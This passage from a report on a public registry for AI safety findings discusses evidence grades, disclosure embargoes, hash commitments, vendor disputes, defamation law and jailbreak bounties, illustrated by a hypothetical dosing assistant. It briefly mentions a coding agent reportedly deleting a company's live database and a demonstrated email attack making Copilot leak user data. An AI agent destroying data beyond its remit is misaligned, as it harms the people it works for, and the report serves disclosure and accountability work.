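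Every record needs a source the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. They held back 52 leads without a retrievable source and excluded them from all statistics. They rated 457 records as high confidence and 30, which relied on second-hand reports, as medium.

This keeps out rumours and stops a widely reported event from counting several times. It also separates harm that occurred, such as a coding agent reportedly deleting a company's live database in July 2025, from harm that someone showed to be possible, such as an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a user's data. Researchers demonstrated the Copilot attack, but nobody documented a victim.

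Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the quotation rule has limits. A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the source can still be wrong. For example, curators could have quoted the 54 invented advisories while they were online. A second person reviewed all 487 records and caught omissions, but could see the first curator's labels, so the review did not measure whether two people would independently classify a case the same way.

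Kumar and his co-authors all work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for AI agents and so benefits if agents look dangerous. They disclose this conflict of interest, and they were planning a correction process independent of the company, but it was not yet running when they froze the data. To their credit, they argue at length against reading their most alarming figure as a sign that agents are dangerous.

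### Why 38% is not a measure of risk

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues' breakdown by how each case came to light shows why this percentage measures neither how often agents cause harm nor how often flaws end in harm.

| How the case came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
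| A failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability that came out through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real attacks and accidents usually become public because they hurt somebody, while researchers who report a flaw responsibly are trying to get it fixed before it hurts anyone. The overall percentage of cases that caused harm therefore depends mostly on how many cases of each kind people published.

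If researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities, with the same low rate of harm, the catalogue would have 686 records, 186 of them with harm. The share with harm would drop to 27%, even though agents would be no safer. The real data show a similar effect. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 involved harm, or 24%. One security researcher's website was the main source for 75 of the 336, none of them with realised harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share to 31%.

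Estimating risk would also require data on how many agents were running and for how long, including those that caused no trouble. Nobody publishes that data, and counts of records in a registry of third-party findings would have the same limitation.

The dosing finding probably wouldn't get into the Agent Incident Registry. Its curators require a feature specific to agents, such as tool use, and an ordinary chat about medicine may have none. They also work from published sources and don't take new findings from outsiders, so the tester would first have to publish the finding somewhere else.

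### Grades for the dosing finding

A registry can combine these approaches by letting anyone file a finding and labelling each record with the strength of its evidence. Three grades would be enough for the dosing case. The staff times below are rough assumptions to show the scale of the work.

| Grade | What the record contains | What somebody has to do | Time | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
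| Claimed | The assistant's name, the access route, the date, and the claim that 12 of 60 answers were dangerous | Screen it for spam and private information | 10 minutes | Anything, including whether the test took place |
| Transcripts supplied | All 60 questions and answers, and an account of how the tester chose the questions | Have a pharmacist read the 12 answers | 1 hour | The tester may have altered the transcripts or left out other tests |
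| Reproduced by another party | The results of a separate test | Ask new questions, read all the answers and write up the result | 1 day | Both testers may have misjudged a dose, or the assistant may have changed |

If the registry received 100 findings a month, screening them would take about 17 hours, which one part-time employee could manage. Checking transcripts would add another 100 hours, some of it by specialists. Reproducing every finding would take 100 working days a month, or about five full-time staff, not counting the work of handling complaints and maintaining the website.

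GitHub's experience suggests that even a well-funded organisation struggles to check every report before publishing it. It reviews vulnerability reports for a database that sends automatic alerts to millions of software projects. In May 2026 it published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories, up from roughly 270 a month two years earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026). Reports still arrived faster than GitHub could review them, and some waited several weeks, although a curator can finish a complete, well-organised report in a few minutes. GitHub decided not to skip verification because it expected that doing so would cause more false alarms.

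A hosted assistant can change within several weeks. If the registry published only reproduced findings, it would miss some true ones because the version that gave the dangerous answers had been replaced before anyone could retest it. The hospital might also buy the assistant while the finding was still waiting to be reproduced.

A registry would do better to publish a finding at the grade its evidence supports and raise the grade later. In an append-only registry, the new grade would be a separate dated entry, so a reader could see that the finding was only a claim in March and that another party reproduced it in April. This eases the conflict between attracting reports and keeping out false ones, since the registry no longer has to set a single standard for both. A false claim can still do damage even when labeled, so a sensible compromise would be to keep findings at the "claimed" grade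 searchable but leave them off the assistant's main page until the tester supplies transcripts.

The registry should also keep the strength of the evidence separate from the seriousness of the claim. People took the SQLite entries seriously because of scores like 9.8, but those scores rated how bad the flaws would be if they existed. A dosing record could say "possible overdose, claimed only". A single "critical" badge would hide the fact that the overdose is only claimed.

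It would be misleading to label a record "verified" because it includes transcripts. A language model could write 60 convincing medical conversations in a few minutes, and invented advisories have looked well documented because they came with line numbers and commands to run. With the label "transcripts supplied", readers would know that there are transcripts to read, without assuming that anyone has checked them.

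### What counts as reproducing it

A second tester should establish whether the assistant still gives dangerous answers to questions of the same kind, and about how often. The result doesn't have to be exactly 12 out of 60. If the assistant's true rate is one in five, 9 or 15 would be unremarkable.

A failed attempt means little if the second tester asked only a few questions. With a true rate of one in five, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of asking 10 questions and seeing no dangerous answer at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one when the true rate is p, a tester needs n questions, where

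n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw at least once, a tester needs to ask 14 independent questions if the flaw appears in 20% of answers, 59 if it appears in 5%, and 299 if it appears in 1%. Rare flaws therefore take many questions to confirm and even more to rule out. If a retest on a newer version of the system doesn't find the flaw, that should not count as a failure to reproduce the original result.

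Someone also has to decide which answers are dangerous. If the second pharmacist sees the first one's marks, she may go along with them, which is the weakness in the Agent Incident Registry's review. Having two pharmacists mark the same answers separately would roughly double the reading time, but it would show whether they meant the same thing by "dangerous".

"Another party" must be independent of the original tester, who could otherwise reproduce the finding from a second account. The registry could let anyone file findings but accept reproductions only from identified people and institutions, such as hospital pharmacies and university groups, that disclose who pays them. Requiring approval only for reproductions would let an unknown outsider put a finding on record while preventing a crowd of fake accounts from raising it to the top grade or lowering its grade.

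With limited staff, the registry would have to choose which findings to reproduce first. GitHub plans to rank its queue by signs that attackers are already using a flaw and by how widely people use the software. A safety registry could prioritize findings that involve serious harm and popular products. The dosing finding would then be near the front of the queue if many patients used the assistant, while a similar finding about an obscure app might stay at "transcripts supplied" permanently.

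## Notice, delay, reply and correction

Once the registry has screened the dosing finding, it has to decide when to publish it and whether the developer sees it first. For decades, software security has had conventions for these decisions. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the vendor gets a fixed time to repair it. The finder or a coordinator then publishes the flaw, usually even if the repair isn't ready.

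### How long software researchers wait

The delay, or embargo, keeps the details from attackers while the vendor writes a patch, and the deadline stops the vendor from postponing the patch forever. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives another reason for a deadline, which is that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often release a flaw themselves to force the vendor to act.

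The length of the delay varies. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets a 90-day deadline and allows extra time for users to install the patch (Willis, 2025). The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, allows a longer delay but no extensions. Transluce, the research group that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws, sets a limit only for security vulnerabilities.

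| Who publishes | Usual wait after telling the company | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw, longer if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 if the vendor fixes the flaw in time | The team names the vendor and product after about a week |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Seven days if attackers are using the flaw; the timetable may lapse if the vendor won't fix it |
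| Transluce, security vulnerabilities in public systems | Generally no more than 60 days | Longer by agreement, if the developer is making a good-faith effort |
| Transluce, behavioral flaws | No set period | Transluce decides case by case |

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early naming. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis wants to help companies that build on someone else's component, because they can't ship a fix they don't know is coming. He accepts that some vendors will get unwelcome attention.

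Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list for the trial, gives some idea of how vendors respond. On 3 November 2026, it showed 57 reports from that year as fixed, with a median repair time of 42 days. Another 44 were still within the deadline, and six had passed it unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The true median is probably longer, since it doesn't yet include the slowest repairs, which are still unfinished. For 46 of the 57 fixed flaws, the list gives no date for when a user's device was first protected.

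### Where the reasoning weakens

An embargo makes sense if a repair is likely and secrecy protects users in the meantime. Neither is certain for the dosing assistant.

People who work on AI safeguards disagree about how quickly developers can fix bad behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines. Both could be right, since a developer might block one family of prompts in days and still have a model that fails on the next. In the dosing case, the developer could quickly add a filter that refuses every question about doses, but it would also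 refuse the questions the assistant answers well.

Secrecy also does little for users when nobody is attacking them. Patients ask the assistant about doses in good faith, and they are safer if they know not to rely on it. Suppose it gets 500 questions a day like the tester's and a fifth of its answers are dangerous. It would give 4,500 dangerous answers during a 45-day embargo and 9,000 during a 90-day one. Publication could prevent some of these, but not all, because many users would never hear of the finding.

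Publishing a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon helps people who want to misuse it. With an open-weight model, the danger may never end, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Waiting 90 days doesn't make the method safer to publish. The registry could still record that the method exists, which model it affects and how serious an independent reader found it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, recommends this kind of selective disclosure where details could enable misuse.

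Transluce's policy handles these differences better than a single deadline would. Before publishing a behavioral flaw, Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the delay, and whether keeping the flaw private would help the public. One reason to publish early is that people could choose safer products, which would be a good argument for publishing the dosing finding early. Transluce may also warn other developers when a security vulnerability is likely to affect them.

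Transluce's policy has broad exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mostly help malicious actors, and some attack prompts it needs to check a repair. It may choose not to notify a developer that retaliates against researchers. It also acknowledges that a non-disclosure agreement could stop it from following the policy at all.

### Embargoes without an end

Non-disclosure agreements can make an embargo permanent. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign an agreement. Anthropic's terms prohibit researchers from disclosing even resolved flaws without its consent. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to tell that company.

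Anthropic has looser terms for jailbreaks of one of its models, Claude Fable 5, that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. So a developer can run a disclosure programme without demanding permanent silence, at least for some dangerous flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell every affected company at once. Both have a stake in the matter, as Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

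A registry could set its delays by the kind of harm:

- For a flaw that harms ordinary users without an attacker, it could give the developer 10 business days and then publish.
- For a method that attackers could use and the developer can probably block, it could wait up to 60 days.
- For a method that would stay dangerous, it could publish a general description and never release the method.

The 10 days in the dosing case give the developer a chance to point out that the tester misread a dosing table or tested a counterfeit app. They aren't meant for writing a patch. The registry could have a pharmacist read the transcripts during the same period, so the notice need not add any delay. If the developer replied on the second day that it did not intend to change the assistant, there would be little reason to wait the other eight days.

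Project Zero's practice of announcing a pending report within a week would be risky for a registry open to anyone. Vendors already take Project Zero's team seriously, but a stranger could attach a company's name to an alarming claim without evidence. Requiring transcripts before announcing a pending report would be fairer.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems independently, issued AEF-1, a standard for such organisations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio among the Forum's founding members and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

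Requirement 5.4 concerns delay. As Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Two evaluators could presumably both comply while allowing very different delays.

Other parts of the standard affect how much say a developer has before publication. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods and controlling its analysis and public report. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, and it publishes errata when it finds mistakes or changes its mind. A registry could likewise give developers advance notice but no veto.

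The standard's rules on independence are more open to criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer pending. He writes that in one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company and the checklist answer was still "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

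AEF-1 separately asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, so they should still mention a job offer, even though the narrow question doesn't cover it. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. A registry should ask anyone who reproduces a finding, and any expert who settles a dispute, about their recent, current and prospective work.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum also published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It calls for evaluators inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Neither document is written for volunteers with ordinary accounts, who have no contract in which to demand editorial control and usually don't need one.

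### Publishing a hash first

A tester who agrees to wait takes a risk. The developer could repair the assistant quietly and claim later that it had found the problem itself, or the tester could face an accusation of having changed the numbers after hearing the company's reply. A hash commitment protects against both. The tester writes up the finding, generates a long random string, and publishes

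commitment = SHA-256(random string followed by the text of the finding)

The resulting hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the text. As with short files in the log, the random string stops people from finding the text by guessing. When the embargo ends, the tester publishes the text and the random string, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, the text is the one the tester committed to.

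Security researchers have long announced vulnerabilities informally before publishing the details. In *Policy and Disclosure*, a discussion thread about Project Zero's trial, one commenter describes researchers posting "Found a nasty vuln" in some product, followed by the hash of a report, and calls Google's scheme a big-company version of this practice.

If the tester published the hash in a witnessed log on 3 March, the commitment proves that the text existed by that date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove who wrote the text, because someone else could copy the 64-character hash and claim it, so the tester should include a name or public key in the text before hashing it.

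A commitment doesn't show that the finding matters, and it can't force the tester to reveal anything. A tester could commit to 20 guesses about 20 assistants, reveal only the one that turned out to be right, and appear more perceptive than they were. The registry can limit this by listing all of a tester's commitments together, each with a promised publication date, so that readers can see that the other 19 have not been revealed.

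The tester could make sure the text eventually becomes public by depositing an encrypted copy and dividing the key among five archives, any three of which could together decrypt the copy. This suits the dosing finding, but not a method that should stay secret.

Separate commitments to the summary, the transcripts and the method would let the tester publish the summary after 10 business days, release the transcripts after the privacy check and keep the method private. If the method never becomes public, its hash is useful only to people who can see the text in confidence. An expert could read the method, check that it matches the hash and sign a public statement about how serious it is.

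Publishing a hash of a finding during an embargo doesn't warn anyone about the problem. A pharmacist who sees 64 characters beside the assistant's name learns nothing that would help a patient, so having published the hash is a poor reason to extend the embargo.

### SaferProducts.gov

The best precedent for handling a company's objections is SaferProducts.gov, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened in March 2011 under a 2008 law that required a searchable public database of reports about dangerous products. Reports can come from consumers, health professionals, child care providers, public safety bodies and government agencies. They can concern a risk of injury, such as a heater that sparks, even if nobody has been hurt.

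Before then, the agency generally had to give a manufacturer at least 15 days to comment and take reasonable steps to check a report's accuracy before naming the company. Congress exempted the new database from that rule and set this timetable instead:

1. The person filing describes the product and the harm or risk, names the manufacturer, gives contact details, and affirms that the report is true as far as they know.
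2. The CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer, where practicable within five business days. It doesn't pass on the filer's name or contact details without consent.
3. The manufacturer can submit a comment and ask the CPSC to publish it. It can also claim that the report contains confidential information or is materially inaccurate.
4. The CPSC publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer. Under a 2011 amendment, it must hold the report for up to five more days if it receives notice of a material inaccuracy.
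5. If the CPSC decides before publication that information is materially inaccurate, it leaves out or corrects that information, or adds a clarification. If it decides this after publication, it has seven business days to do the same.

An ordinary report should appear about three weeks after someone files it. The CPSC publishes any comment from the manufacturer with the report, but doesn't delay the report if the manufacturer doesn't respond.

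Under the CPSC's regulations, information is "materially inaccurate" only if it is false or misleading in a way important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. The company has to identify the passage and provide evidence. It could succeed by showing that another firm made the heater, but probably not by showing that the report got the colour wrong. The site also carries a notice that the CPSC doesn't guarantee the accuracy of what it publishes.

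This procedure would work well for the dosing finding. The developer would learn of it within a week, and the pharmacist could read it, with any reply, about two weeks later. The 2011 amendment also requires the CPSC to ask for a model or serial number, or a photograph, when a report lacks one. Congress evidently recognized that similar products can be hard to tell apart, even when they are physical objects with labels.

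An append-only registry would have to change the last step, because the CPSC can remove an inaccurate report and leave no public trace. The registry would keep the old text available, with a prominent notice of the correction.

### The Company Doe case

In the first major legal challenge, a manufacturer sued the CPSC in federal court in Maryland in 2011 to stop it from publishing a report that linked one of the company's products to an infant's death. The court let the company appear as "Company Doe" and sealed most of the case, which kept the company's name from the public. In 2012 the court ruled that the report was materially inaccurate and barred the CPSC from publishing it.

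The CPSC dropped its appeal, but Public Citizen and two other consumer groups challenged the secrecy. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that the sealing had violated the public's right of access to court proceedings, and that the company should not have been allowed to use a pseudonym. The court found that the company's wish to protect its reputation didn't justify the secrecy. The unsealed papers identified the company as Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers.

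A court had examined the report and found it misleading, and its ruling on the report itself stood, so this was not simply a case of a company burying the truth. The case is a good argument both for letting companies contest reports before publication and for making those challenges public. A registry entry could show that a developer has challenged a finding, with the date and the grounds, even while the finding itself is on hold.

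### Disputed entries in CVE

CVE uses a much lighter procedure. When someone disagrees that a reported issue is a vulnerability, the record can carry a "disputed" tag. The record stays public, and the CVE programme takes no position on who is right. It may add references or a note about the vendor's view to help readers decide.

A "disputed" tag is easy to add to a finding and doesn't let the developer block publication. But a pharmacist who sees only the tag can't tell whether the developer claims that the tester forged the transcripts or merely that a particular dose is acceptable for adults. And if a developer disputed every finding, most readers would learn to ignore the tag, even when the dispute had merit.

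CVE has a separate status, "rejected", for records that shouldn't exist, such as those for the invented SQLite flaws. The record keeps its number, and a notice replaces the description. This is better than silent deletion, but readers can no longer see the original claim in the record itself.

### When the developer says it is fixed

Suppose the developer replies to the March finding that it added a dosing filter in May and that the assistant is now safe. The tester repeated the test in June, and three of the 60 answers were dangerous. The registry could respond in four ways.

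| Response | What the pharmacist sees in June | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the finding | Nothing | She doesn't learn about the March answers or the three in June |
| Label it "disputed" or "fixed" | The finding and one word | "Disputed" is wrong, because nobody denies the March result, and "fixed" isn't established |
| Publish the reply alongside | Both tests and the developer's statement | She has to weigh them herself |
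| Refer it to an arbiter | An expert's decision, when it arrives | It takes time and money, and the assistant may change again |

Hiding the finding is the worst choice, and Hugging Face gives model owners a similar power over scores on their pages. Publishing the developer's reply alongside the finding works best here. The developer doesn't dispute the tester's finding about March, so an arbiter would have little to decide. The developer's new claim is about a later version, and a new test is the way to check it.

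An arbiter is useful when the two sides disagree about a fact that a third person could settle. Suppose the developer objects that three of the 12 answers gave doses within the limits on the drug's label. A pharmacist with no tie to either side could read those three in about an hour. If she agreed with the developer, the registry would add a correction reducing the count to nine out of 60, or 15%, and the page would show the new figure first, followed by the old one. Leaving "12" at the top and putting the correction at the bottom would be technically accurate but unfair to the developer.

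An accusation of forgery is harder to settle. With the tester's permission, the developer could show the arbiter its stored copies of the 60 conversations. If these matched the tester's copies, that would be strong evidence that the test took place. A mismatch would be less conclusive because the developer controls the logs, though falsifying them would be a serious risk for the company.

Many developers may not reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company may avoid documenting risks because the documents could later help someone prove negligence. The registry should record the date it notified the developer and, if no reply comes, note "no reply" without treating silence as an admission. Developers should be able to reply at any time, and testers should be able to respond to those replies. CERT/CC already posts authenticated vendor statements, including those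 that disagree with its own assessment.

A correction also has to reach people who have seen the original. After MITRE rejected the SQLite entries, the Dutch national cyber security centre had to withdraw its own warning. A registry could notify subscribers and send corrections to every site that displays its records. Printed copies, such as one of the March finding on a hospital noticeboard, would still be uncorrected.

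### Who could sue, and where

A developer that thinks a finding is false could sue the tester, the registry's operator or both for defamation. The CPSC faces less risk because US law generally bars libel claims against the federal government, but a private registry would not have that immunity.

American law protects testers fairly well. A company suing over a statement on a matter of public interest usually has to prove that the statement was false. If the company counts as a public figure, it also has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts differ on when a company is a public figure, but a famous AI developer would often be one in a dispute about its main product.

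In a close precedent, Bose sued the magazine *Consumer Reports* for writing in 1970 that instruments heard through a Bose speaker seemed to wander about the room. A trial court found the statement false and made with actual malice. The Supreme Court sided with the magazine in 1984 because an inaccurate description of what the reviewers had heard didn't amount to actual malice. An honest tester who had misread a dosing table could make a similar argument. But the case lasted more than a decade, and a volunteer could run out of money long before winning. Many US states have laws that let courts dismiss weak suits over public speech early, but these laws vary in strength and there is no federal version.

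Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives the registry's operator separate protection. It generally shields a website from liability for what its users write, but not for what the website writes itself. The tester would therefore be responsible for the claim that 12 answers were dangerous, while the registry would be responsible for any grade it assigned or a headline by its staff calling the assistant "lethal". A label such as "Transcripts supplied" is easy to defend because it describes what is in the file.

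In Europe the rules vary by country and often favour the company more. In England, a defendant who argues that a statement is true has to prove it, although a company can sue only if the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. English law also provides a defence for publishing on a matter of public interest. In Germany, a person who states a damaging fact about a company generally has to show that it is true. The tester would want the transcripts in any country, and they could decide the case in England or Germany.

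European operators also have more to do after a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is exempt from liability for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. A complaint counts as knowledge only if it lets a diligent host recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that a medical judgment is wrong may not meet that standard. A cautious host might remove the finding anyway, because that takes less work than checking whether the complaint meets the standard. An operator that edits or grades entries may also find it harder to claim the exemption for them.

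A 2024 EU directive against abusive lawsuits requires member states to let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early in cross-border cases about public participation. This could help a tester sued by a developer in another country, but national law still governs purely domestic suits.

A registry based in the United States would have some protection from European judgments, because a 2010 law stops US courts from enforcing foreign defamation rulings that fall short of American free-speech standards. The law would not protect a tester who lives in Munich. Careful wording helps in any country. "On 3 March, 12 of 60 answers in the Android app exceeded the maximum dose on the drug's label" is much easier to defend than "this company is poisoning patients", and more useful to a pharmacist.

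### Obeying a court order without rewriting the log

The operator must remove a finding if a court orders it, even if the registry is meant to be a permanent record. A design that made removal impossible would put the operator in contempt of such an order.

Keeping transcripts and descriptions outside the log makes most removals simple. But the log would still hold the system's name, the test date and the counts, which the company may object to. The operator can stop showing that entry's contents and keep publishing its hash. In the four-entry example, the other proofs need only "e95d", not the finding behind it. Because the hash stays public, an entry that might have to be hidden also needs its own random string.

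The operator would log the removal like any other, naming the court and the scope of the order, unless the judge had forbidden that too. If the order applied only in Germany, the operator could block the finding there and leave it visible elsewhere, though EU law doesn't prevent a court from ordering removal worldwide. The order might not bind archives with their own copies, but the operator shouldn't send readers to them to get around it.

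If an appeals court later reversed the order, the operator could restore the finding, and anyone, including the developer and the tester, could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the wording in the meantime.

Settlements need a rule because a tester facing legal costs may agree to withdraw a true finding. The registry could record the withdrawal as a new entry, ask whether a settlement required it, and leave the original finding in place. Companies would then gain less by pressuring testers. But a tester might be unable to settle if the company insists on full removal, which only the registry's operator can provide.

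## Who would file findings

A tester who might have to defend a finding in court needs a good reason to file it. The registry as described pays testers nothing, and choosing questions, saving transcripts and answering the developer's objections could take a volunteer several days. Existing collections give some idea of how many people would do this.

| Collection | New records | Required fields on the form | What the filer gets |
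|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | 48,171 in 2025 | Varies by authority | A citable number, and sometimes credit or a bounty from the software maker |
| AI Incident Database | Roughly 300 incidents a year (an estimate) | 7 | A public entry and a place in the list of submitters |
| AVID | No yearly count found | 6 | A public entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | No yearly count found | 15 | No public entry |

The estimate for the AI Incident Database comes from two figures. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, extracted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. The database's editors later gave the number 1633 to a case that began on 26 July 2026. That makes about 500 new incidents in 19 months, or a little over 300 a year. Editors also add older cases, so the true rate could be somewhat different. The rate has been rising, and Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the count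 for the first 10 months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

Few of these incidents began as findings that an outsider sent in. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that at least one published report supports each incident, and that editors decide what counts. So an outside submission is usually a link to somebody else's article. The database publishes a leaderboard of submitters and a calendar of their contributions, so anyone who knew which names belonged to editors could separate editors' submissions from outsiders'. There doesn't seem to be a published total for either group.

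The database also has a category called "issues", for harm that has not happened yet, and the dosing finding would fit there. But the database probably gets far fewer than 300 first-hand findings like that a year. The 100 findings a month in the earlier staffing example would be almost four times its entire intake. For a new registry that relied on volunteers, 100 findings in the first year might be a good result, though that is a guess.

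### Whether cost and reward explain the numbers

One hypothesis is that the number of filings depends on what filing costs and what filers earn, and is a poor guide to their quality. ERC-8004 fits this hypothesis, since feedback costs a few cents at most and the system received more than 150,000 records in under four months, many of them from probable Sybil reviewers. Bounties also fit, since Piao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that paying for reports brings in more of them.

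Open-source software provides a better test, because flaws became easier to find while the reporting channels stayed much the same. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that researchers using language models were sending so many reports that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams".

The AI Incident Database and AVID don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis. Their forms are short and free, and the AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports, yet CVE gets about 150 times as many records as the AI Incident Database. Making filing easy and free evidently isn't enough to attract many reports. CVE doesn't pay filers either, but CVE identifiers are useful to software makers, security companies and researchers building a reputation. The comparison is rough because many people look for software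 flaws full-time.

The hypothesis also becomes impossible to refute if "reward" includes anything a filer might want, because every large collection must then have offered enough of it. The narrower claim that cash drives the number of filings is false for CVE and probably true for bounties.

Evidence on quality is mixed. The invented SQLite flaws show that easy filing can let in false reports. But Joos (2026) reports in The Decoder that VulnCheck, a security company, traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall, so the extra published reports were no less likely to matter to attackers. However, exploitation is only one measure of quality, and the figure excludes rejected reports.

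### Bounties that buy silence

Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 40% ran a bounty. Another 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no channel that the researchers could find. Thirty-three bounties published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty of these paid the same as for ordinary software flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

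A registry can struggle to compete with the largest rewards. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which set the terms for the earlier round, put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement.

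If a researcher thinks a jailbreak has a 5% chance of winning the $50,000 bounty, the expected payment is $2,500. The registry offers something to list on a CV, and filing there first would probably disqualify the researcher from the bounty. Most people would therefore try the bounty first. The agreement bars winners from publishing, and it may also cover what unsuccessful researchers found.

Some researchers refuse to sign such an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They also quote a Hacker News user who worked in the field and thought the agreement was a lot to ask. These are only a few opinions, and people who accepted the terms can't easily reply.

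A registry would lose less to bounties than it first appears, because bounties seldom cover the findings it could publish in full. It shouldn't publish a working method for getting help with a biological weapon anyway. Seven of the policies that Piao and colleagues read mentioned hallucination (false answers presented as fact), but only one accepted reports of it. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Content problems such as toxic or false output accounted for 41% of public incidents in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about them.

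These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and the market has changed a little since then. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear suggestions for reducing the risk. The dosing tester might qualify if OpenAI ran the assistant, but a dangerous answer that appears one time in five may not be consistent enough.

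### What a registry could offer instead of money

A registry would have difficulty paying filers itself. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes eight years of work on a tight budget at the AI Incident Database, where hosting costs are now rising. McGregor hopes that companies selling compliance services will sponsor the database, because he thinks philanthropy is poorly suited to funding maintenance. A registry that paid $500 for each of 1,200 findings a year would need $600,000, not counting the cost of checking them, and the payments would attract junk filings.

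Giving filers credit costs much less than paying them. If each finding had a permanent identifier and a named author, an academic could cite it in a paper or list it in a job application. CVE numbers already work this way for security researchers. The dosing tester may not need citations, so this would mostly increase filings from universities and evaluation groups.

Funders and conferences could also require filing. An author who described a flaw in a deployed system would have to give the flaw's record number before the paper appeared. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they stopped publishing clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and registrations rose sharply. A rule like this doesn't ensure that the records people file are useful.

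It would also produce few records. Piao and colleagues counted 359 papers on AI security and safety at four leading security conferences from 2020 to 2024. There were only about 80 a year even in 2023 and 2024, and many probably did not concern a product the public was using. A rule that covered the large machine-learning conferences would reach more authors.

The easiest change would be for reporting forms such as FLARE-AI to deposit a copy of each report in the registry automatically. The tester has already written the report for the developer, so filing a second copy takes no extra work. The form could ask whether the registry may publish the report after the embargo, and state plainly that publication is permanent. Of the three methods, only this one would help the dosing tester much.

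### How often companies answer

Many people who report a flaw mainly want the developer to fix it. If developers answered quickly and well, fewer testers would bother to file a public record. Two attempts to warn many companies at once give some idea of how developers respond.

| Study | Companies contacted | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| *Whisper Leak* | 28 providers of language models | Four named companies deployed fixes; others declined, and several never answered |
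| *Your Mailbox Is Mine* | 67 makers of AI email tools | 22 acknowledged the problem (33%), but it remained unfixed at publication |

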